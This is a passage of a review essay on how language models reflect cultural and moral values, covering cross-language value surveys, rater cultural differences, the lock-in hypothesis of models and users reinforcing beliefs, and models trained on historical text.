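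Political violence is an exception to the flattening, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from a single question, and "political violence" could suggest a scuffle at a protest in one language and a bombing in another.

The method also creates some of the shrinkage. Twelve of the countries and territories were surveyed only in Spanish, so the model's scores for Guatemala and Uruguay must be identical. English makes up 86% of Kenya's score, which puts it close to Britain's regardless of what the model has learned about Kenya. This partly reflects real use, because a user's language is often the only clue a model has to where they live. But the study tests what a model infers from language alone, not what it knows about Kenyan views.

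### Naming the country

Telling a model whose views to give works better than asking in their language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on 63 questions in 11 languages. Thirty-nine came from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, which grew out of a study of employees at an international company. Each language represented one country, except Arabic, where some of the data covered several.

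The researchers calculated the correlation between the models' answers and people's answers across the countries. A high correlation means that a model gives higher scores for the countries where people also give higher scores. The table shows the averages.

| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answer as a human | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, answer as a person from the country | 0.38 | 0.28 |
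| English, answer as a person from the country | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the language shifted the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but often in the wrong direction. The clearest example is the question of whether suicide can be justified. Models using local languages varied across countries about as much as people did, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.47 for models and 0.49 for people. But the correlation between the models' answers and people's answers was only 0.08.

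Models' judgments of homosexuality varied much less than people's. The variation was 0.59 for people, 0.10 for models using local languages, and 0.29 for models given an English prompt that named the nationality. For abortion, the corresponding figures were 0.45, 0.07 and 0.18.

Whatever the prompt, the models leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Across the 23 World Values Survey questions whose answers varied enough to compare, answers to Hindi prompts had a correlation of 0.25 with Indians' answers and 0.70 with Americans'. Asking in English for an Indian person's view lowered the correlation with Indians' answers to 0.20, but asking for an Egyptian person's view raised the correlation with Egyptians' answers from 0.26 to 0.48.

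Naming a nationality can also bring out clichés. When asked to answer as a Dutch person, Gemini described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade".

Some of the differences between people's answers may come from translation. The German survey describes casual sex as sex with frequently changing partners, and the Arabic one describes it as sex outside marriage. A model that gave the same answer in both languages would seem to flatten a moral difference, even though part of that difference came from the wording of the question.

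### Too much agreement, or too little

Country averages can't show whether models reproduce disagreement within a country. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, examined this with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. It treats a survey as a test with an unknown answer key and infers the key from the respondents' answers, giving more weight to people who tend to agree with the others. It also measures how strongly the group shares one set of views:

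strength of consensus = λ₁ / Σλ,

where each λ is the strength of one pattern of agreement among the respondents and λ₁ belongs to the strongest. A value close to 1 means that nearly all the agreement follows one pattern.

The study covers 10 countries and 12 subjects from the World Values Survey. Ten models answered as people from each country under six prompts, which gave 60 artificial respondents per country. The table shows four subjects in the five less ethnically diverse countries: Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands.

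| Subject | Questions with the same consensus answer | Models' strength of consensus minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | +0.12 |
| Religious values | 80% | +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly reached the same consensus as people but overstated it. On science and technology, they agreed with one another, but often on different answers from people's. On happiness, people shared a consensus that the models didn't reach. Across all 12 subjects, each compared in the less diverse and the more diverse countries, the models agreed with one another more strongly than people did in 18 of 24 cases.

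The excess agreement is less surprising because the artificial respondents were not independent. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and each model counts as six respondents. The result is still a serious warning for anyone who wants to replace a survey with a set of models, because their respondents would not be independent either.

### Choosing between cultures

Giving advice often means choosing one culture's answer over another's. A family deciding how to share its duties could divide them by age, by ability or equally. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 such dilemmas, each with ten unlabeled answers. The answers represented ten groups of countries from GLOBE, a study of organizational behavior in 62 societies.

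All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. The Germanic answer came next at 12.4%, followed by the sub-Saharan African answer at 11.5%. The models chose the Middle Eastern and North African answer 5.8% of the time and the Eastern European answer 5.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Nordic answer more often than any other model did, at 30.6%.

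The average shares are clearly skewed but far from concentrated in one category, with an effective diversity of about nine out of a possible ten. Each model faced each dilemma only once, so the study doesn't show whether a thousand people with the same problem would all get the same advice.

The benchmark has no human comparison either. OpenAI's o3 wrote all the answers from GLOBE's scores, one person checked them, and the models saw everything in English. If o3 made the Nordic answers sound more considerate, people in Cairo or Warsaw might have preferred them too. The above-average share for sub-Saharan Africa also doesn't fit a simple preference for the West.

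### The raters' values

A model's values come from the raters used in post-training as well as from its training text. If the raters who judge which outputs are offensive or unsafe come mostly from a few countries, the model may learn what offends people there.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, a Google DeepMind study presented at ICML 2026, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets that would show whether raters' geo-cultural values matter. Only eight of 1,062 candidates recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. In one of the eight, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values and history.

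Saakyan and colleagues built a statistical model that accounted for how strict each rater was and how bad each item was. They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and finally cultural zone. Zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, even with the demographics already included. The effect was usually small. On average, adding zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by 4.6%, so two people from the same zone can still disagree a great deal.

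Groups of countries that differ little on average can still disagree about particular items. The researchers sorted countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they stress survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if it was likely that only one group would judge it unsafe, since a developer without raters from that group would pass it as safe. One example is a comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

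About 10% of the items in most of the datasets were culturally sensitive. This figure depends heavily on the threshold, which required only that the pattern be more likely than not. If a group has k "unsafe" ratings out of n, the formula for the probability that most of the group would agree is

P(θ > 0.5), with θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

For the five traditional raters, this figure is 98%. But the rules allowed as few as three raters per group. If two of three raters in one group call an item unsafe and none of the three in another group do, the item scores 0.64 and counts as sensitive, although changing one vote would mean it no longer counts. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the overall rate to about 3%.

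More varied raters would show developers which groups an item offends, but not what to do about it. A model that avoided everything any group found offensive could not criticize the Catholic Church, or perhaps any church. Avoiding every culture's taboos would narrow the range of views a model can express, even if every group had been consulted.

Models can't yet replace the missing raters. Four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, were tested on predicting each group's judgments. On the one dataset with ratings from all four groups, they did not consistently do better than a program that labels everything unsafe. Two smaller models were somewhat better at finding items on which the groups disagree, which could help developers decide where to spend money on human raters.

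### What a survey score leaves out

A model's survey answers may be a poor guide to the advice it gives. Huang and colleagues also gave their models a standard values questionnaire, and the results correlated at only about 0.3 with the models' choices in the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 0.4 for people. The dilemmas were multiple choice too, so they also differ from a conversation in which a user explains a problem and argues with the reply.

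*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the difference between a model's answers and its conduct as an agent the response-behavior gap. It cites evidence of a similar gap in people, including studies suggesting that professional ethicists behave no more ethically than others. Psychologists have spent decades working out when a questionnaire supports conclusions about a person, but a questionnaire that works for people may not work for a model. For example, a model might rate leisure as unimportant only because it is an AI and has none.

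Countries are also a poor substitute for cultures. In the study by Vicario and colleagues, Hindi alone represents India, leaving out everyone who would rather answer in Tamil or Bengali. Basque makes up 0.08% of Spain's score, so a model could lose everything distinctive about Basque moral views while barely changing its result for Spain.

### Should an assistant answer like the population?

A model that reproduced the survey results perfectly might still be a bad assistant. If a woman in Cairo asks what Egyptians think about divorce, the answer should match the survey as closely as possible. But if she asks whether to leave her husband, such a model would in effect pick an opinion at random. It would tell one woman that divorce is never justified and another, in the same situation, that it always is. Giving everyone the majority's view would make the advice consistent, but it would leave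 out the minority's view.

Some mismatches between a model's moral judgments and a population's are also desirable. Every large survey includes people who think bribes can be justified, and few users would want an assistant to reflect that view when advising a customs officer. An assistant that matched the national average could harm a gay teenager in a country where most people condemn homosexuality.

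These are good arguments against copying, but they don't justify the present defaults. An assistant that ignores the surveys still has to answer, and the tested models answered more like Germans or Americans than like Indians. Vicario and colleagues argue that answers should agree across languages when the truth can be verified, but that a moral answer could reasonably reflect the society that speaks the language. That is hard to apply to a Turkish speaker in Berlin, who could get different advice about the same marriage by switching to German.

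A more modest aim is for an assistant to know which moral views people hold, explain them fairly when they matter to a question, and not assume that the user shares the local majority's. The surveys can't test this because they record positions without reasons. Two people may both give divorce a 3, one because they believe marriage is a sacrament and the other because divorce hurt their children. A model could match every number in the World Values Survey and still fail to explain either view in a way the person who holds it would recognize.

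## The lock-in hypothesis: models and users reinforcing each other's beliefs

People's views can move toward a model's, but comparing the model's answers with a survey treats those views as fixed. A biased autocomplete tool can change the opinions people report weeks later, and what they write afterward may become training data. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop eventually leads a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change, a state they call lock-in. In their account, models learn beliefs from people and reinforce them, people grow more confident in those beliefs, and the next models learn from the result. Lock-in differs from model collapse, in which only the models change from round to round.

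Lock-in is more than a loss of diversity, because diversity can also fall when people come to agree on something true. Qiu and colleagues treat falling diversity as an early sign of lock-in, not proof.

### How recycled opinions outweigh evidence

In the paper's formal model, a language model and its N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Every round, each of them takes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. The users combine their own measurements with the model's latest estimate, and the model combines its own measurement with the users' latest estimates. Users don't talk to one another.

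Each estimate comes with a level of confidence, which is higher when the estimate rests on more measurements. The members' confidence, q, changes by

q(next) = p + Wq,

where p is the confidence that each member's own measurements justify, and W lists how much each member trusts every other. A trust of 1 means accepting another member's stated confidence in full, and a trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

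Adding up confidence like this is correct only if the sources are independent, and here they aren't. A user's opinion goes into the model's estimate, comes back to the user, and counts a second time as if it were new evidence. Suppose the model trusts each user by λ₁ and each user trusts the model by λ₂. On a round trip from the model to all N − 1 users and back, the weight of an opinion is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Lock-in happens when

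(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Below this threshold, recycled opinions fade and everyone's estimate approaches the true number. Above it, confidence from recycled opinions grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows at a steady rate. The group becomes increasingly certain of an estimate that mostly reflects its earliest errors.

With 100 users, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough for lock-in. If trust didn't change with group size, lock-in would seem almost certain for a commercial model with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group gets larger. If a model gave all its users a combined weight of 1, its trust in each user, λ₁, would be 1/(N − 1), and the number of users would cancel out. Lock-in would then require users' trust in the model, λ₂, to be above 1, meaning they trust the model more than themselves.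 The risk of lock-in therefore depends on how training weighs users' opinions, which the researchers didn't measure.

The theorem also defines "false" very strictly. It rules out settling on exactly the true number, so if the truth is 10, a group that settles on 10.01 is locked in to a false belief. When trust is only just above the threshold, many rounds of measurements influence the estimate before it settles, and the final error may be small. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything AI systems learn independently of people, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge would work against lock-in. Moral views have no true number to measure, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

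Recycled beliefs can do harm even if nobody's confidence grows. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a group in which each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages their belief with those of their contacts and with the output of an AI system trained on everyone's beliefs. The group always reaches agreement, and the paper measures how far the agreed belief is from the average of the original evidence. If the system updates slowly, its designers can weight people's beliefs in a way that reduces this gap across a wide range of communities. No such weighting exists if the system updates too quickly, because it is then learning mostly from beliefs it has recently influenced.

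Acemoglu and colleagues also studied a population in which a majority and a minority each listen mostly to their own group. Giving the minority's beliefs extra weight in training can protect those beliefs when the groups are moderately separate. When the groups are very separate, the loop can amplify the extra weight until the minority has too much influence. Local systems, each trained on people who know about one topic, improved learning in every environment. Replacing them with a single global system made beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

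### A hundred copies of one model

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, another copy, presented as an expert, read all the opinions and sent a summary to the 100 copies, which then revised their views. A larger model then placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extremes.

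On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg were initially split, averaging about 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

Averaging can't explain that result, because it would have left the group near 0.5. Something else pushed the opinions to one side, perhaps a bias in GPT-4.1 Nano, which simulated every participant. The researchers also told the copies how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. The simulation shows that lock-in can happen among copies of one model, but it is weak evidence about people, who have different experiences and can check claims against other sources.

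### Chat logs before and after new GPT versions

For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected it by offering free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, to anyone who agreed to share their chats. Qiu and colleagues started with about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year, and removed about 98,000 that looked automated.

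A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and software arranged all 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and only those in users' messages. The researchers measured diversity as

D = 1 − log(average of T/Tᵤᵥ) / log T.

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree. Tᵤᵥ is the number of concepts on the smallest branch that contains two concepts drawn at random from the messages. D is 1 if the concepts in every pair are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if the smallest shared branch always has 1,000 concepts, D is 0.5.

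This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose that 999 pairs out of 1,000 are completely unrelated and the remaining pair is one concept repeated. The average of T/Tᵤᵥ is then about 1,000, so D is again about 0.5. D is therefore a poor way to detect losses in the long tail, because it could fall just because users mentioned a popular topic slightly more often, even if every rare topic was as common as before.

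Over the full year, the diversity of these moral, political and religious concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers' stronger evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Using a regression kink design, they fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, then tested for an abrupt change in slope rather than a sudden drop.

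The researchers could test three switches between model versions, and the trend in their main measure turned downward at all three. The table compares the date each version's training text ended with the strength of this evidence, which the researchers judged across several measures.

| New version | Old version's text ends | New version's text ends | Evidence for a downward turn |
|---|---|---|---|
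| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | September 2021 | September 2021 | Strong |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | September 2021 | September 2021 | Ambiguous |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | April 2023 | December 2023 | Strong |

The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 had a clear downward turn on only two of the six measures.

### Do the drops show a feedback loop?

The dates in the table are a serious problem for the hypothesis. One of the two strongest results comes from a switch between GPT-3.5 versions, but the pretraining text for all of those versions ended more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so it couldn't have included anything ChatGPT had influenced. The dates come from Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models*, and OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613* and *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* pages give matching dates for the models they cover.

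OpenAI may have used newer conversations in post-training, which the dates don't necessarily cover, and the hypothesis allows for feedback through post-training. But nobody outside the company knows whether these versions learned more from recent users than the versions they replaced. If diversity turns downward whether or not the new version was trained on newer text, the more likely cause is something common to all version changes.

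A change in the model's behavior is one possible explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of toxic replies dropped sharply after OpenAI's June 2023 update, one of the three switches. Most of the users' toxic messages were sexual. If the new version refused more of these requests, some users would have given up or repeated them. Either reaction could change the diversity of users' messages without the model having learned anything from them.

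The mix of users and tasks also changed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and compared them with people in a longer version of WildChat. Copilot conversations became more complex during 2024, mostly because new users behaved differently from the start. Individual users changed very little. In WildChat, requests to generate text rose from 22.8% of conversations to 55.3%, and simple factual queries fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. These shifts could change the range of moral concepts that users mention even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

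Qiu and colleagues reply that such changes are usually gradual, so they shouldn't cause an abrupt change of slope on the day of a switch. They add that competitors' releases didn't coincide with the switches. Their reply reasonably addresses a slow shift in tasks, but not changes that the new version itself causes. A smoothly curving trend can also look like a kink if the fitted curves have the wrong shape. A useful check would be to run the same test on dates without a new version, as Yakura and colleagues did with the release of ChatGPT.

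As a second answer, the researchers compared messages from each of the most active 1% of users with that person's own earlier ones, adjusting for time, language, conversation length and other factors. More version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, based on 181 users, a result this strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. WildChat also identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, which Hicke and Tomlinson consider unreliable because people change networks and share connections.

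Even a lasting change in the same person's messages could have another cause. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests. Most people settled into habitual phrasing within a few sessions but began experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If people also explore new topics with a new model and then settle down, diversity would rise and then fall without any feedback loop. This is only a possibility, because Zhu and colleagues studied phrasing rather than topics, and a switch between two versions of GPT-3.5 is much less noticeable than a move to GPT-4.

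Finally, the argument depends on WildChat's users resembling the people whose conversations OpenAI might learn from. WildChat's users don't seem typical. Among users active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot conversations.

The logs are therefore weak evidence for a feedback loop. Users' messages seem to have changed around some of the switches, but we can't tell why from the logs. Messages also don't always reflect beliefs, since someone who asks for a story about a corrupt priest may be devout. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. They suggest a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for randomly chosen people, which could show whether the answers change what those people later believe.

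### A minority view over ten rounds

An invented example shows how much depends on whether people change their minds. Suppose 20% of people hold a view, and models voice it half as often as it appears in their corpus. In each round, people write 70% of the new text and models write 30%, and this text becomes the next corpus. If h is the share of people who hold the view and c is its share of the corpus, then

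c(next) = 0.7h + 0.3(c/2).

If people never change their minds, h stays at 0.2 and c settles at 0.14/0.85, or about 16.5%. The view is less common in the corpus than among people, but it doesn't disappear, because people keep writing about it.

Now suppose that people also move a tenth of the way toward the models' output each round:

h(next) = 0.9h + 0.1(c/2).

After ten rounds, 11.3% of people hold the view. The share then halves about every 12 rounds, falling toward zero. Keeping all the old text in the corpus would slow the decline but not stop it.

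The table compares these two cases with two others. In one, models voice the view as often as it appears in the corpus. In the other, people move toward the models' output but also a tenth of the way back toward the original 20% each round, perhaps because their families or experiences keep reminding them why they held the view.

| Assumptions | People who hold the view after ten rounds | In the long run |
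|---|---|---|
| Models halve the view, people don't move | 20% | 20% |
| Models are faithful, people move | 20% | 20% |
| Models halve the view, people move | 11.3% | 0% |
| Models halve the view, people move but are also pulled back | 14.1% | 12.6% |

The halving starts the decline, but the view disappears only because nothing pulls people back. With a modest pull, more than half as many people as before still hold it. An experiment with writing suggestions, for example, might estimate how far people move toward a model in one session, but that estimate can't distinguish between the last two rows. That would take evidence of what happens to people's views afterward.

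This loss has a different cause from lock-in in the formal model. A model that reproduced views in proportion to how common they are would not cause this loss. In the formal model, however, even an accurate summary of people's beliefs can lock in an error, because people mistake their own opinions, repeated back to them, for independent confirmation. Making models more representative would therefore address the loss but not the lock-in.

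### Shared and personalized models

A model of writing style from July 2026 includes a permanent pull of this kind. In Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, a style is a set of shares, one for each feature, such as a word or a type of sentence. Each author has a current style p and a preferred style r that never changes, and uses a language model with style q. In every round,

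p(next) = (1 − α)p + α[(1 − λ)r + λq].

Here α is how quickly authors change and λ is how strongly they conform to the model. The last row of the table above follows the same rule, with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5.

Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements: a shared model that never changes, a shared model updated with everyone's writing, and a personalized model for each author. A personalized model learns partly from its own author and partly from everyone, with ρ as the author's share. If all authors conform equally, the difference between any two authors' writing shrinks to a fixed fraction of the difference between their preferred styles.

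| Arrangement | Fraction that remains | With λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shared model | 1 − λ | 50% |
| Updated shared model | 1 − λ | 50% |
| Personalized, ρ = 2/3 | (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) | 75% |
| Personalized, ρ = 1 | 1 | 100% |

All three arrangements preserve some variety as long as authors don't conform completely, and personalized models preserve the most. When authors conform equally, updating a shared model changes the style they gather around from the model's original style to an average of their own preferences, but it doesn't bring them any closer together. When authors differed in how strongly they conformed, simulations with an updated model ended with less variety than those with a fixed one. In simulations of personalized models, the final diversity score tripled, from 0.057 to 0.171, as ρ rose from 0 to 1.

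The paper also explains why authors might conform too much even if they understand the consequences. An author who adopts the common style is easier to read, but makes it harder for everyone else to stand out. Suppose readability is worth 3 to each author, while keeping their own style and being distinctive are each worth 1. By the paper's formulas, authors will choose to move two-thirds of the way toward the model's style, although they would all be better off moving only halfway. Doshi and Hauser described a similar dilemma among people writing stories using ideas from AI.

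Personalization can preserve only the variety that users bring to it, so it would not save a custom like Nettlemas that none of them remember. Qiu and colleagues also warn that it could replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, though their formula makes this less likely than it sounds. With a single user, N − 1 is 1, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to be above 1, which means the user or the model would have to trust the other more than itself. When 100 users share a model, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in.

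No study has yet tested which arrangement preserves the most variety in practice. Thejaswi and colleagues say their settings are illustrative, not estimates of real behavior. They propose following writers over time as they use fixed, updated or personalized assistants. Such a study could measure how far people's styles move toward the model's. If it also included periods without an assistant, it could measure how much of their own style comes back.

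## Learning values from text of different periods

Text written before chatbots existed can't have been influenced by them, so researchers can use it to check whether models and users are reinforcing each other's beliefs. It is also evidence of values that few people now hold. Both uses depend on how much old text a model learns from and how well the model represents it.

### How old is the training text?

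The web text in training corpora seems to be mostly recent. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated that 92% of the pages in C4, a filtered corpus of web pages, dated from 2011 to 2019. The estimate used the dates when the Internet Archive, which stores copies of websites, first recorded each of a million sampled addresses. However, the archive had recorded only about 65% of C4's addresses, some of them months after the pages appeared. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that documents less than five years old dominated two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. Two collections of academic papers, by contrast, included some from before the internet.

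For most corpora, these dates show when a web page went online, not when its text was written. If someone put the 1841 description of Ireland online in 2014, it would be dated 2014. The share of old writing is therefore probably higher than the dates suggest, but it is unclear by how much.

Page dates can also mislead someone looking for cultural change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the number of different websites in three corpora doubled or tripled in 2017. Common Crawl expanded its coverage that year around a list of the million most popular sites, so much of the jump probably came from the change in crawling rather than a change in what people wrote.

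Training a model on recent text doesn't necessarily make it favor the recent past, and there is little evidence that models do. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) added invented publication dates to search results and had seven models rank them. All seven ranked passages higher when they had newer dates, though the effect was smaller in larger models. An assistant with a search tool could therefore pass over an old account of a custom because of its date. In medicine, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were 25–54% as accurate on superseded guidelines as on current ones.

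Other results point the opposite way. *Set the Clock* (2024) found that models trained on text up to 2022 mostly answered questions with knowledge from earlier years, such as 2019. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, reports that models did better on earlier periods in a test covering 600 historical societies. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) tested models on Polish school-leaving exams and found nearly perfect scores on antiquity but large differences between models on the twentieth century. The antiquity scores may be high just because exam questions on that period repeat the same well-known facts. None of these studies measured values, so there is little direct evidence that models favor recent values over older ones.

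### How models portray the past

Heuser (2025) argues in *Cultural Collapse* that models idealize culture, making it more regular and agreeable than it was in any real period. He generated 15,018 poems with nine models, including GPT-4, and used software to detect rhyme. When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, 93–99% of each model's poems rhymed. In a historical sample, the share was 84–91% for three centuries but fell to 4% among postwar poets. Even when the prompt ruled out rhyme, the models rhymed 53% of the time.

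Among the poems Heuser looked for in training data, rhyming ones were no more likely to appear than others, so post-training is a more likely cause. He gave two versions of Llama 3.1 the first five lines of postwar poems and had them write the rest. About 10% of the base model's completions rhymed, compared with about 60% for the version trained to follow instructions. This is good evidence that instruction training increased rhyming in one model, but Heuser didn't make the same comparison for other models or other kinds of idealization.

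He also asked models to list authors published by the American publisher Random House in a given year between 1950 and 2000, with each author's race. About half of the 43,876 invented authors were white, compared with 90–95% in reality. Someone who learned publishing history from these lists would badly underestimate how many writers the industry excluded. But the prompt offered the options "White, Black, Person of Color", which may have suggested an even mix. In a similar test on English-language fiction since 1800, most models made 90–100% of the authors women, when the real figure was 40–50%. The models' figure is so far from both history and any plausible ideal that the prompt may partly explain it.

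Recency bias is a poor name for this combination of errors because the poems resemble nineteenth-century verse, even though the lists of authors resemble what a publisher today might prefer to have published.

Newer models portray the past much better than older ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts, mostly from 1831 to 1930. In the hardest tasks, a model had to write as a particular kind of person might have, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. On a scale where authentic answers average 90, GPT-4o scored 26 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7.

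In most of the remaining errors, recent models exaggerate whatever differs most from the present. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody at the time would have, and women are too pious. The models flatten a period into its best-known features, much as GPT-4 flattened West Javanese food into *seblak*.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have tried to avoid modern influence by training models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Prompting an ordinary model did not work well in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025), where GPT-4o continued passages from 1905–1914. A program that estimates when a text was written dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on period text helped, but experts could often still pick out the real passage.

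*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller model, TypewriterLM. Similar projects exist for Polish from before 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) and Classical Chinese from before 1840 (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

Keeping all later material out is hard. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series that began before 1913. The library's records had dated later volumes by the series' first year. Researchers can test for leaked facts like these, but Luo and colleagues point out that later social values are much harder to detect.

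Post-training can reintroduce modern expectations. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers during training, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this stage. A historian who asks talkie about marriage may therefore get an answer shaped partly by Claude's ratings.

A cutoff date also doesn't show which years a model covers well. Lüshi-1840's coverage thins before 1840 because the court chronicles that dominate its later material end in 1820. Officials didn't compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856.

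Talking to such a model can change how people see moral history. Many people believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people chat with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgments. Before and after the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. The researchers chose contested subjects, such as married women taking paid jobs, and this choice probably made the past look worse. They also warn that talkie's answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed.

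### ProgressGym: following and predicting moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to use old text to teach AI systems how values change. They worried that a system trained only on today's preferences would help make today's moral mistakes permanent. A system trained the same way when most people accepted slavery would have learned to accept it too.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. By the paper's figures, more than two-thirds of it comes from one collection of legal documents. For each of nine centuries, they trained two sizes of Llama 3 further on that century's text, producing 18 models to represent people of the past. They then measured each model's values with 5,104 questions and condensed the answers into 19 scores.

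ProgressGym sets an AI system three tasks. The first is to follow values as they change from one century to the next, and the second is to predict later values. In the third, the system and simulated people influence each other, because the system's output becomes training data for the model that simulates those people.

Qiu and colleagues compared two approaches: retraining the system on each century's preferences as they arrive, and training it on a forecast that continues the trend. For example, if support for a view rose from 40% to 50% over a century, a simple forecast for the next century would be 60%.

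| Task | What earns a high score | Best score, following | Best score, forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Matching the current century's values | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predict | Matching later centuries' values | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Coevolve | Moving simulated people toward later centuries' values | 38.65 | 38.96 |

The best scores on each task were only about 1% apart, so forecasting had no clear advantage. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

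The simulated people are the weakest part of the experiment. The thirteenth-century model is a version of Llama 3 further trained on some medieval text, so it started with modern views, and the researchers acknowledge that their models reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. The scoring is also questionable because the second and third tasks reward closeness to later centuries, so whatever came later counts as progress. If slavery had spread in the twentieth century, a system that predicted its spread would have scored well.

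*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists ProgressGym among several approaches to handling norms that change over time. Another is to judge a system by how well it satisfies people over a long period, not after each answer. A direct successor to ProgressGym could replace its simulated people with models like talkie, at least for the last two centuries. Too little text survives from the thirteenth century to train a capable model from scratch.

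### What a text is evidence of

A better model of the past would still be a model of texts, which are indirect evidence of values. A text reflects what its author valued, but also what a publisher or government would print. *Chronologic* includes a question about how much the British official Thomas Macaulay contributed to introducing Western education in India. An 1882 colonial government report said his advocacy was decisive. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, before Macaulay's famous memorandum. Someone who had only the report could mistake the government's view for India's.

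Many people never wrote anything that a library would keep. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text, and published writing overrepresents the experience of elites. The boys who carried nettles through Cork probably didn't write books about it, so the surviving accounts describe how the custom looked to the kind of people who wrote books.

A recent text may also reflect a model's suggestions. Suppose 60% of people who value family above everything else mention family in an essay about a festival, and 20% of other people do. A mention then multiplies the odds that the writer is in the first group by 3. Now suppose an assistant adds a mention of family to half of the essays that lack one. The shares rise to 80% and 60%, so a mention multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. More of the essays now mention family, but they are weaker evidence of who values it most.

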